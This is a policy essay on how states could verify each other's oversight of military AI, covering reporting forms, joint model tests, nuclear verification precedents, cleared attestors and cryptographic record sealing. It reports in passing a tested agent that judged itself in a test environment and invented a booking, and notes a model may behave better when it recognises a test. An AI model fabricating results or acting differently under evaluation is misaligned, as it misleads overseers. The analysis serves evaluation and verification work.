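The definition in the first entry matters most, because a state could make every later answer look good by choosing a narrow one. Palestine's 2024 reply describes one way to do this. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it acts "without human intervention", an operator's "mindless click" might exempt it from the rules. The form should therefore ask whether a system that requires such a click still counts as autonomous.

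For each item, the state would give an answer, write "none" or write "withheld for security". It could not leave an item blank, because a blank may mean the figure is secret, the figure is zero or nobody has counted. A government that writes "withheld" at least commits itself to the claim that it has a figure.

Sweden could complete the first half of entry 3 and parts of entries 2 and 5 using its 2024 reply. China and Israel would have to supply new information for almost every line.

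Entries 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 reveal almost nothing about weapons. If the totals in entries 4 to 7 are very small, the state could combine totals from several years, as with published review counts, or write "fewer than five".

Each state that files a form could send every other filer up to three written follow-up questions a year. The UN would post the questions beside the form with any answers, and note which questions went unanswered. Because only filers could ask questions, governments that want answers would have a reason to file.

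The form would do less to remedy the lack of checking. UN staff could point out a missing entry or a total that is inconsistent with last year's, but they could not inspect the records. A government could still invent its figures, though auditors, opposition legislators and former officials at home might recognise them as false.

The same convention's amended protocol on mines already requires its parties to report each year on matters such as national legislation. Adding a similar duty for military AI would take consensus, so Russia could block it. But a few governments could begin without a conference decision by agreeing on the form among themselves and filing it each year as a working paper.

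## Demonstrating test procedures together on a neutral model

In a UN filing, a government can name the office that tests its military AI, but readers cannot tell whether the testers are competent. Two governments could assess each other's testers by testing the same neutral model, a harmless one that no party has fielded, and comparing their work. Because the model is neutral, neither government would have to show the other a weapon.

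### How a joint test would run

Suppose two rival states agree to test how well a model finds lorries in public satellite images of civilian ports.

1. They choose the model. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, is convenient because each side can run its own copy. Each side declares in writing that it has not fielded the model or anything built from it. This rules out some obvious candidates. Meta, for example, opened its Llama models to American national security agencies in November 2024.
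2. They collect images taken after the model's release, so that its developers cannot have trained it on them.
3. They fix the pass mark, the scoring rules and the reasons for discarding an image before anyone runs a test.
4. Each side supplies half of a held-back set of images, which the other side receives only after both have frozen their test software. Otherwise a team could tune its software to the images.
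5. The teams run the tests separately, with their own staff and software, and keep full logs.
6. They exchange results and look for the causes of any differences.
7. They publish a joint report that includes the disagreements they couldn't resolve.

Some differences between the two sides' scores will be due to chance. If each side uses its own sample of 400 lorries and the model's true detection rate is 90%, each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. The gap between the two scores then has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so chance could easily explain a gap of up to 4 points. The scores should agree much more closely if both sides use the same images.

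The sides could avoid most disagreements by running identical software, but then matching scores would only show that both can follow instructions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by a network of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests a compromise. It recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but lets them use different prompts when they want to find the best a model can do. It also recommends that they record every change of method and check automated graders against human judgement. The guidance does not cover red-teaming, so armed forces worried about decoys would have to write their own procedures for it.

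### The safety institutes' exercises

The same network, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has already tried most of these steps. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks | Main source of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading, 14 languages | Software settings and prompts |
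| First half of 2025 | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated parts | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Human and AI graders |
| July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking | Unnamed | Tasks for AI agents, which use tools and act in several steps | Graders and ambiguous tasks |
| June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three unnamed models | 12 routine office and personal tasks | Separately built test environments |

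The first exercise shows how easily competent teams can get different results. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9% on school maths problems, while Britain's team scored it at 94.8% and the United States' at 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs, and traced the gap to the software that read the model's answers and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

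On the reading test, the model scored 82.7 in the American run and 73.3 in the British one, and this time the gap was not due to an error. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed the American test and failed the British one. A pass mark therefore means little unless the states also agree how much effort testers may put into getting good answers from the model. For this reason, the institutes discussed registering their methods before future tests.

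In the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts and compared an AI grader with human graders. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that the AI and human graders disagreed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. Often the model had started with a warning but then given harmful advice, and the AI grader had treated the warning as sufficient.

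Agents were harder still to grade. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that AI graders disagreed with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. Human annotators also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Military testers would argue similarly about which pickup trucks count as military vehicles, so they should agree on the labels before the test.

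The EU's AI Office helped run the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Changing the agents' prompts or removing individual tools had no significant effect on their success, and the choice of benchmark mattered most. Two states that want to compare their testing should therefore probably spend more time negotiating the test items than the settings.

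### The latest round

The most recent joint test appears to be the one by Singapore and South Korea. Each institute designed six tasks, such as answering a customer without revealing confidential records, and both ran all 12 tasks ten times on each model. They shared the marking criteria and used the same AI grader, but built their test environments independently.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model completed 58% of its runs on Singapore's tasks correctly and safely in Singapore's environment, but only 35% in South Korea's. On the Korean tasks, Singapore found that this model met the most criteria for correctness, while South Korea found that another did. Unrealistic settings can also change an agent's behaviour. In one run, an agent could not open a booking website, decided that it was in a test environment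 and invented the reservation.

These institutes were friendly and had planned the exercise together, so rivals should expect gaps at least as large. A gap alone is therefore poor evidence of cheating. The team's response is more informative, because a team that did the work can produce its logs and explain its choices.

The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and issued its guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes that meeting but does not mention a newer joint test. No defence ministry or armed force is among the named participants in any of the four exercises. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists experts from research institutes and companies for the third exercise. The exercises show that governments can test a model together, but they provide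 no evidence about how any country tests its weapons.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, ran a joint technical exercise on underground nuclear testing, a far more sensitive subject than a neutral model. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited their underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it because they disagreed about how to check the limit.

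The Reagan administration thought estimates from distant seismometers were too inaccurate. Outside experts expected the estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about 1.3 after calibration for the Soviet site, so a test at the limit might have looked like anything from 115 to 195 kilotons. The administration preferred CORRTEX, a method in which a team lowers a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion.

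In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the governments then agreed to explode one device in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, and both sides would measure each explosion on site. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) records that the first explosion took place on 17 August 1988 with Soviet scientists present.

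On 14 September, the day of the second explosion, the White House said that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness of CORRTEX, our preferred method" (Reagan Library, 1988). This statement is suspect because it came so quickly, from a government that had already chosen its method. But the experiment did help. The two countries signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

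The experiment proved that each side could bring its instruments to the other's test site and get a usable measurement. It left open whether either country had kept to the limit in earlier tests, although an explosion of known size at Semipalatinsk made it easier to estimate the size of other Soviet tests from a distance. Each host also had to let foreign scientists see its site, its geology and how it prepared a test. Instruments so close to a bomb might pick up signals that reveal something about its design, so the 1990 protocol allowed the host to block those signals.

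Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI testers have no equivalent of the CORRTEX cable, which measured the size of the explosion itself. A test script only measures how a model did on the items in the script.

### A stand-in for a warhead

Britain and Norway came closer to a neutral model. They wanted to practise checking that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping Norway acquire one, so they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed country called Torland, and Britain played Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The Norwegians dismantled an object based on a radioactive cobalt-60 source, which stood in for an imaginary "Odin class" bomb, according to the UK government (2012).

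Another UK government document describes the exercise's two stages. In December 2008 the British inspectors toured the Norwegian facilities and negotiated what they would be allowed to check. In June 2009 they returned to monitor the dismantlement. During the second visit, the teams tested two prototypes of an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object but shows inspectors only a limited result. The UK government (2010) told other parties to the treaty that this was the first field test of the technology the two countries had developed together. In 2010 Britain took the role of Torland and hosted the Norwegians.

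The exercises showed that a country without nuclear weapons can help design inspections that both sides can carry out. They revealed almost nothing about British warheads, because the stand-in contained no weapon design and the first two visits took place in Norway. For the same reasons, they did not show that Britain had dismantled anything. They also tested the detection device on cobalt, so it still has to be shown to work on plutonium.

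Later work looked at the people involved. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a report by the two governments, describes six exercises on what gives inspectors confidence, designed with King's College London and carried out with students from universities in six countries, including Russia and the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that a separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily that confidence could be disrupted. Teams testing a neutral model should therefore agree beforehand on what happens when a computer fails or someone wants to repeat a run, since either could look like cheating.

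### From the neutral model to the secret systems

A state could keep one excellent team for joint exercises and still field its weapons untested. Suppose, with invented figures as in earlier examples, that 90% of states with sound oversight would test the neutral model well, as would 60% of states with sham oversight. A good performance has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises confidence that the oversight is sound from 50% to only 60%. A poor performance lowers it to 20%, because a state that cannot test a harmless model well is unlikely to do better with a complicated weapon.

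A state could narrow the gap most directly by running the same script on a secret system in front of a cleared witness. The witness would confirm that the script was the same, the system was in service and it met the pass mark, but would not disclose the scores. If 70% of states with sound oversight and 10% of those with sham oversight could complete both the neutral test and the witnessed one, success in both would raise confidence that a state's oversight is sound from 50% to 88%.

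This works only if the test script fits the secret system. A test built on satellite images can run on targeting software that analyzes such images, but not on a drone that detects vehicles from the side through smoke. The states should therefore choose the neutral task with the secret system in mind, even if another task would be easier to arrange.

A witnessed run also covers just one system, which the host may have prepared specially. The host could instead number its covered systems and let the other side draw a few at random. If 5 of 20 systems had never been properly tested, three draws would have a 60% chance of including at least one of them.

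Three cheaper measures would help too:

- The state sends the unit that tests its weapons and names it, so that readers can look for the same unit in audits and test summaries.
- It runs the script on a retired military system and compares the results with the original test records. This shows what its testers did before they had a foreign audience, though a newer system may share the old one's weaknesses.
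- Each side secretly alters a copy of the neutral model, for instance so that it misses lorries with white roofs, and asks the other to find the fault. This is a better test of skill than following an agreed script, but a team that fails also shows its rival what it can overlook.

### What the exercise gives away

The choice of test items can reveal what a state worries about. If a state insists on images with smoke and camouflage netting, or vetoes images with snow, the other side may guess that the state's systems struggle with those conditions. The states can reduce this risk by taking their categories from a published list, or by each sending a long list to a third country that merges them without saying who proposed what.

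The other drawback is the risk that rivals would learn to field more reliable weapons, which CNAS feared from published test procedures. This risk is higher in a joint exercise because experts help one another. Singapore's maths score improved in 2024 because three teams debugged the code together, and rivals who did the same would be giving each other technical assistance.

Sharing general test methods with a rival seems acceptable. The safety institutes already publish theirs, so a rival would gain little from seeing them. Everyone also benefits if a rival's drones are less likely to hit a passenger ship or start a fight by mistake. The case for sharing is much weaker for tests that show how to see through decoys or resist jamming, because those mainly make a weapon more effective in combat. A joint exercise could therefore focus on mistakes about civilian objects.

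### A possible American and Chinese test

The United States and China now have a forum where they could propose such a test. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

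After President Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text called it the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which otherwise nearly match. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement.

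The United States and China added testing to the agenda of their AI dialogue in November. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments planned to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing such models.

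As of early December 2026, neither government had publicly proposed a joint test on a neutral model. At the Brookings Institution in October, experts discussed practical steps for the dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* addresses military AI more directly, recommending that governments share lessons from testing it and train technical, military, political and legal experts in the subject.

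Lim and Kok list mistrust, competition and accusations of AI theft among the obstacles. Using an open-weight model avoids accusations of theft, since both countries can already download it. A first test could use the lorries at civilian ports, without involving either country's armed forces. Testing would provide evidence about military oversight only once the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army sent their own testers. The two militaries could start by sending observers.

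## Letting cleared auditors or allied peers inspect and attest

A joint test on a neutral model can show that a country's testers are competent, but not that they have examined the systems its forces use. Checking that requires someone to read the secret files. If the certifying state (the host) won't admit the receiving state's inspectors, it can admit someone else, who then signs a statement (an attestation) that they checked a particular fact about its oversight.

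The host has to trust the inspector not to leak secrets, and the state receiving the attestation has to believe the inspector is reporting honestly. Few people meet both conditions. A retired general from the host's own army probably won't leak the files, but probably won't convince a rival either.

### Three kinds of attestor

| | Cleared domestic body | Ally's experts | Neutral body |
|---|---|---|---|
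| Who might serve | Retired judges and engineers with security clearances | Officials who review the ally's own weapons | Inspectors from an international agency |
| Who pays | Parliament, ideally | Each government pays its own staff | Member states, by an agreed formula |
| Who grants access | A law or, failing that, the minister | The minister, under an agreement with the ally | The host, under a treaty or contract |
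| What the host can refuse | Little, if the law is strong | Anything it doesn't share with that ally | Anything outside the agreed question |
| Whom the signature convinces | Legislators at home and some allies | Other allies | Possibly rivals |

A domestic inspection body should be outside the chain of command, so that nobody who orders or buys weapons can pay, promote or dismiss its members. The state's audit office could do the job if its staff have the technical knowledge.

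An ally's signature is weaker evidence to a reader who thinks states with sham oversight could easily get one. Suppose, with invented figures, that another ally and a rival are each 50% confident that a state's oversight is sound, and that both assume 90% of states with sound oversight could get an ally to sign. The other ally might guess that 15% of states with sham oversight could too, so the signature would raise its confidence to 86%. The rival, expecting allies to cover for each other, might put that share at 60%, so its confidence would rise only to 60%.

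### Existing peer reviews

European armed forces already assess one another's aviation regulators. MAWA Forum's *EMAD R* (2025), a guide from Europe's military airworthiness authorities, explains how one authority decides whether to recognise another's work. The two agree on what to compare, and the one being assessed completes a long questionnaire, giving evidence for each answer. The other authority studies the answers, then sends a team with security clearances and audit training. The team records which safety goals the host hasn't met and whether the gaps are tolerable. By default each authority pays for its own work, and the guide recommends a fresh review every four years.

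The visit is short, and the guide says that judging whether the other country's certification standards are appropriate would take months. In August 2026, Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) listed recognised regulators in 13 countries, none of them a rival. Recognition can be partial, as with Norway's, which covers maintenance but not the certification of aircraft. The MAA warns that British engineers must still analyse a recognised regulator's work before using it, so even among close allies, recognition reduces checking but does not replace it.

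These reviewers have a good reason to be strict because their own crews may fly in the other country's aircraft. An ally may lack a similar incentive when it signs a letter to assure a rival that a state's military AI is properly overseen.

Competitors in the nuclear power industry review one another. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, has Russian, Chinese and American members. Its teams visit each plant about every four years and follow up two years after each visit, according to WANO's *Peer Review*. Members now also send data on around 60 indicators every quarter, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*.

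The public learns little from these visits. Each plant gets a confidential safety rating, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), and WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) notes that non-members can't use the database of results. Confidentiality probably makes operators more candid, but it also means the reviews do more to improve plants than to reassure outsiders.

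Other nuclear reviews are more open. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also sends teams to plants, and they return after 12 to 18 months, according to its *OSART Mission Highlights 2016–2018*. Once the restrictions on a report end, people in the industry can ask to see the results. ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews* describes a review of ageing reactors in 19 European countries that drew more than 2,300 questions from reviewers, experts and civil society. A state that wanted frank reviews of its military AI could keep the findings secret but publish the date of each visit, the number of recommendations and how many the team found complete when it returned.

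Intelligence watchdogs have tried cooperating without sharing secrets. In 2015, the review bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland began parallel investigations into how their intelligence services exchanged data on foreign fighters. Each body read only its own country's files, and secrecy laws prevented them from showing one another what they had found. In 2018, they jointly warned that this left a gap in oversight, because the services could share secrets across borders but the watchdogs could not. Two allies could use the same method for military AI by asking their domestic bodies to answer the same questions. No foreigner would see a secret file, but each body would have to accept the other's findings without seeing the evidence.

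### From the standard to the signature

An attestation could take six steps:

1. The two governments agree on the standard. "Does the file contain a legal review dated before the weapon entered service?" is a better question than "Is oversight adequate?", because a false answer would be a plain lie rather than a generous opinion.
2. The ministry lists its covered systems, numbers them and freezes the list. The names can stay secret.
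3. Someone draws files at random. The receiving state could do this itself by video link, since it would see only numbers.
4. The attestor reads those files in the ministry's own rooms and interviews the officials who signed the reviews.
5. Officials remove secrets from the draft letter. They may delete a description of a weapon, but they may not change a count or a conclusion.
6. The attestor signs the letter and sends it straight to the receiving state, so the ministry can't shelve an unwelcome one.

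Secrets are most at risk in the fourth step. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for protecting them, called managed access, which apply when one party demands a "challenge inspection" of another's site (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*). The host may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose, or admit only one inspector to an especially sensitive area.

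In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. A defence ministry could similarly redact a weapon's range and target list while showing the date, the signatures and the reviewers' reasons. If it withheld the whole file, it could let the attestor interview the reviewer instead.

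Nobody has tested these rules in a real challenge inspection. No party has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, which implements the convention. The rules are a good source of ideas, but there is no record of how a determined cheat would exploit them.

### How many files to open

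Suppose 10% of a large set of files lack the required review. As with the drone's clean trials, the chance that a random sample of 29 files contains no fault is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

So 29 files give a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. With 28 the chance is just under 95%.

An attestor needs to open fewer files when the set is small, because each file found in order raises the share of faulty files among those left. If 4 of 40 files lack a review, the first file picked at random has a 36 in 40 chance of being in order. If it is, the second has a 35 in 39 chance, and so on. After 21 files, the chance of having missed all four faults is about 4%.

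| Share of files without a review | Files to open in a large set | Files to open in a set of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 29 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | 31 |
| 2.5% (one file in 40) | 119 | 38 |

The right row depends on how small a failure would matter. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted verification to catch any militarily significant violation in time to respond. A single unreviewed drone that chooses its own targets might be militarily significant, unlike an unreviewed program for ordering spare parts. An attestor could therefore read every file on weapons that attack people and sample the rest. With only 40 systems, it would be simpler to read all the files.

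### Systems missing from the list

An attestor who samples from the ministry's list can't find a system that the ministry left off it. Suppose a state has 50 covered systems but lists only the 40 it has reviewed. The attestor could read all 40 files and find every one in order, even though the other 10 systems had no review.

To look for unlisted systems, the attestor has to start from records the ministry keeps for other purposes, such as payments to contractors. If each of the 50 systems had its own contract, a random draw of 10 contracts would have a 92% chance of including at least one for an unlisted system. This check works less well if secret programmes have separate accounts that the attestor can't see.

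The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with incomplete lists of facilities by allowing challenge inspections at any facility, "declared or undeclared", according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Few states would accept that for their armed forces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which need no new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know about the hidden activity and how loyal they are, so a secret project with 12 carefully chosen engineers could easily escape detection by either method.

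### What the letter should contain

A useful letter might include this passage: "We drew 21 of 40 files by lot on 3 March. The ministry withheld two of them. All but one of the other 19 contained the required review."

Even a few refusals can greatly reduce the chance of finding a fault. In the example with four faulty files out of 40, a sample of 21 has a 96% chance of including at least one faulty file. If the ministry knows which files are faulty and may withhold any two of the 21 without replacing them, the chance that the attestor sees a fault falls to 34%. A letter that reported only "all 19 files we read were in order" would hide this. The report on a challenge inspection must likewise assess how much access the host gave and whether it was enough for the inspectors to do their job.

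The letter should also state:

- the edition and date of the standard
- who appointed and paid the attestor, and whether the attestor has worked for the ministry
- how the attestor looked for systems missing from the list
- the reason for each refusal, and what the host offered instead
- every exception the attestor found, and whether the ministry has corrected it
- which software versions the files covered
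- how many passages officials removed from the text

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host state can ask the inspectors' organisation to leave confidential data out of the final report, but the organisation decides whether to agree. A defence ministry would probably insist on the final say over what stays secret. The attestor should then have the right to refuse to sign if the ministry's cuts make the letter misleading.

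### The Trilateral Initiative

In the 1990s, Russia, the United States and the IAEA tried to use a machine instead of a person to check plutonium whose shape and composition were secret. The plutonium came from warheads the two countries no longer needed, and they wanted the agency to confirm that it stayed out of weapons. Like Britain in its exercises with Norway, they were bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they could not simply let international inspectors look at it.

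Russia proposed the Trilateral Initiative, which started on 17 September 1996, according to the Acronym Institute's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative* (1997). Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the partners settled for showing that a container held a substantial amount of weapons-grade plutonium, because trying to prove that an object was a warhead or part of one would have raised far greater security concerns.

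They looked for an instrument that could do this without being able to detect anything secret, but found none. They therefore put standard instruments behind an information barrier. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the design:

1. The host puts the closed container in a shielded box.
2. Detectors measure the gamma rays and neutrons that come from it.
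3. A simple computer checks whether plutonium is present, whether there is less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, and whether the mass exceeds an agreed minimum.
4. The inspector sees only a yes or a no to each question. The prototype used green and red lights.

The host had to be sure that nothing else could leave the box, so the design included shielding against stray signals and one-way data connections. The computer had no hard drive, and if anyone opened the equipment during a secret measurement, a security watchdog device cut the power and erased the data.

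The inspector, in turn, worried that a dishonest host could build a box that always showed green. To test for this, the inspector could measure an unclassified sample in "open" mode, with all the data visible, then measure it again in "secure" mode and check that the answers matched. The designers also kept the measuring equipment separate from the security controls, so that it received no signal about which mode it was in. This made it harder to rig the box to give correct results only in open mode.

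American scientists demonstrated a prototype in June 1999 and another the following summer. At the second demonstration they measured a real weapon component in front of a Russian delegation, which then chose the unclassified sample for the repeat measurement.

The prototypes also showed how secrecy and reliability conflict. Occasional faults appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, and engineers spent a long time looking for the cause because secure mode hid the data they needed. Inspectors could not calibrate the box on typical secret objects and had to use unclassified samples that might be quite different.

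A harder problem was who should supply the box. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains that if the IAEA supplied it, American or Russian security officials would examine it by methods they would not disclose. The agency would then have to make sure the officials hadn't altered it. If the officials rejected the box, they might not say why or even give it back. The partners agreed that they should design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they had settled how.

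By November 2001 the United States, Russia and the IAEA had almost agreed on a model contract between the IAEA and a nuclear-armed state. But the new Bush administration did not support a disarmament agenda that included the project, and President Putin's government was less keen than its predecessor. A separate US-Russian deal on plutonium had also drawn attention away from the project. In September 2002 the two governments declared the work a success and ended it. They never negotiated the agreements needed to put the work to use. The speakers at a later seminar called this a lost opportunity, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

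The working group's final report said that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. This seems too optimistic, because nobody had settled how to authenticate the box. The partners had not agreed on a budget either, though one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year. Mayhew thinks they could have resolved these issues with more time, and attributes the project's end mainly to the loss of political support. Calling the project a feasibility study also made it easy to abandon. American and Russian laboratories kept improving the box until 2010, but neither government was obliged to put any plutonium in it. States that want attestations should therefore commit to a small first inspection on a fixed date, even with imperfect procedures.

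### A barrier for software

A similar barrier for military AI might be a sealed computer that runs an agreed test on a secret model and shows only "pass" or "fail". Inspectors could use the neutral model as the unclassified sample, running it in open mode and then in secure mode.

But software is harder to check than plutonium. The host could load a different model from the one in its drones, and a model that recognises the test might behave better than usual. *Verification for International AI Governance* expects technical and political barriers to limit agreements on the detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Cryptographic proof may eventually help with some of these problems. Until then, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology, and using cleared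 people is the simplest way to provide that access.

### Captured auditors, friendly allies and leaks

A domestic attestor may come to depend on the ministry for money, future work or a security clearance. Who pays the attestor seems to matter a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

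A state could use the same remedies by giving attestors a single fixed term, paying them through parliament and having a second team reread some of the files. It should also announce any withdrawal of an attestor's clearance, because a ministry that controls clearances can quietly remove a critic. A rival may still suspect that the arrangement is staged, but staging it would require the cooperation of the attestors, the second team and the people who pay them.

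Allies are harder to make independent. An ally may use the same targeting software, rely on the host for intelligence or want the alliance to look responsible. But some allies have strong reasons to look for faults. Britain lost two airmen to an American Patriot battery in 2003, and its forces may one day operate beside American drones. The host could offer a list of ten friendly countries and let the receiving state choose which one inspects. This would stop the host from choosing the most lenient inspector itself, though the shared interests would remain.

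Cleared people can also leak secrets, deliberately or because a foreign service recruits them. Five more readers on a domestic body would add little to that risk, because about four million Americans already hold or qualify for a security clearance. A neutral body is riskier because its staff are foreigners, and the CIA has penetrated inspection teams before, in Iraq. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the accusing and the inspected state from the inspection team, but either government could still recruit an inspector from another country.

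The best protection against leaks is to show the attestor less. To confirm that a review took place, a neutral inspector needs the decision, its date and the reasons, but rarely the test scores. The ministry can keep the scores in a separate folder for a domestic attestor, who checks that the weapon met the pass mark. If the neutral inspector leaked everything, a rival would learn mostly about the host's procedures and little about how to defeat its weapons.

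## Sealing records and proving facts about them by cryptography

An attestor can report what the ministry's files contain on the day of the visit, but the ministry may have rewritten them beforehand. Simple cryptographic methods can expose such rewriting. More elaborate ones can show how a secret model performed in a test without letting the other side see the model.

### Sealing review files

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used public standard, always produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A ministry can therefore publish the hash of a review today, as a cryptographic commitment, and show the review next year. Readers can then hash the review themselves to check whether anyone has changed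 it.

A ministry with 200 review files can commit to all of them at once by building a tree:

1. It hashes each file.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 100.
3. It repeats this until one hash is left. The numbers fall to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, with a dummy value filling the gap whenever a level has an odd number.
4. It publishes the last hash, called the root.

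The tree has eight levels above the files. If an attestor later asks for file 13, the ministry hands over the file and eight other hashes from the tree, one for each level. The attestor hashes the file, joins the result to the first of the eight, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the eighth step produces the published root, file 13 was in the tree. The eight hashes take up only 256 bytes, and a tree of a million files would need 20 hashes.

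Suppose the ministry publishes a new root on the first of every month. In September one of its drones hits a bus, and investigators ask for the legal review from February. If nobody wrote one, an official could forge it but could not find eight hashes that connect the forgery to the March root. The same check would expose a genuine review that someone edited after that root was published. The check shows only that a file existed by 1 March, so a ministry that wants to prove dates more precisely has to publish more often. It should also send each root to the receiving state, because it could replace a root on its own website without anyone noticing.

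A dishonest ministry might seal two versions of a review, one approving the weapon and one refusing it, and later open whichever suited it. To prevent this, each case needs a fixed place in the tree. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for checking commercial AI services, includes each record's position in its hash. A ministry could use the case number as the position.

### Why each file needs a salt

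The first of the eight hashes that the attestor receives with file 13 is the hash of file 14. If file 14 is a long report, the hash reveals nothing about it, but file 14 may be a standard form with a system number from 1 to 200, a month, and the word "approved", "returned" or "refused". Only 7,200 such forms are possible, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second. A rival that obtained the hash could find the matching form and learn which weapon the reviewers had refused.

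The remedy is a salt, a string of random bytes that the ministry adds to each file before hashing it. With a 32-byte salt, a rival would have to try about 10⁷⁷ possibilities for every form. The ministry reveals a file's salt only when it opens that file, so each file needs its own salt. If the ministry loses a salt, it can no longer prove anything about that file.

The ministry can also hash each part of a review separately, with its own salt. It could then open the date, the decision and the reviewer's name while the test scores stayed sealed. Anyone checking an opened file could estimate how many files exist from the number of hashes needed to open it, since eight hashes mean between 129 and 256 files. Adding dummy files would hide the true number.

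A root by itself is almost worthless as evidence, because any government can publish 32 random bytes. It becomes useful when someone outside the ministry chooses which files to open. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone causes an accident, and that 95% of states with sound oversight could open a review sealed before the drone entered service, but only 40% of states with sham oversight could. An observer who was 50% confident that a state's oversight was sound would become about 70% confident after the state opened such a review.

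### A shielded computer that signs test results

Sealing works for documents, but a test score depends on running the model. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a shielded area whose memory even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip holds a secret key from its maker and uses it to sign a statement identifying the software running inside.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to test a model that its owner won't show to the auditor, with questions that the auditor won't show to the owner:

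1. The shielded area starts up and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that ties this key to the software.
2. The owner and the auditor each check the signature. The owner then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The software runs the test and releases only the overall result.
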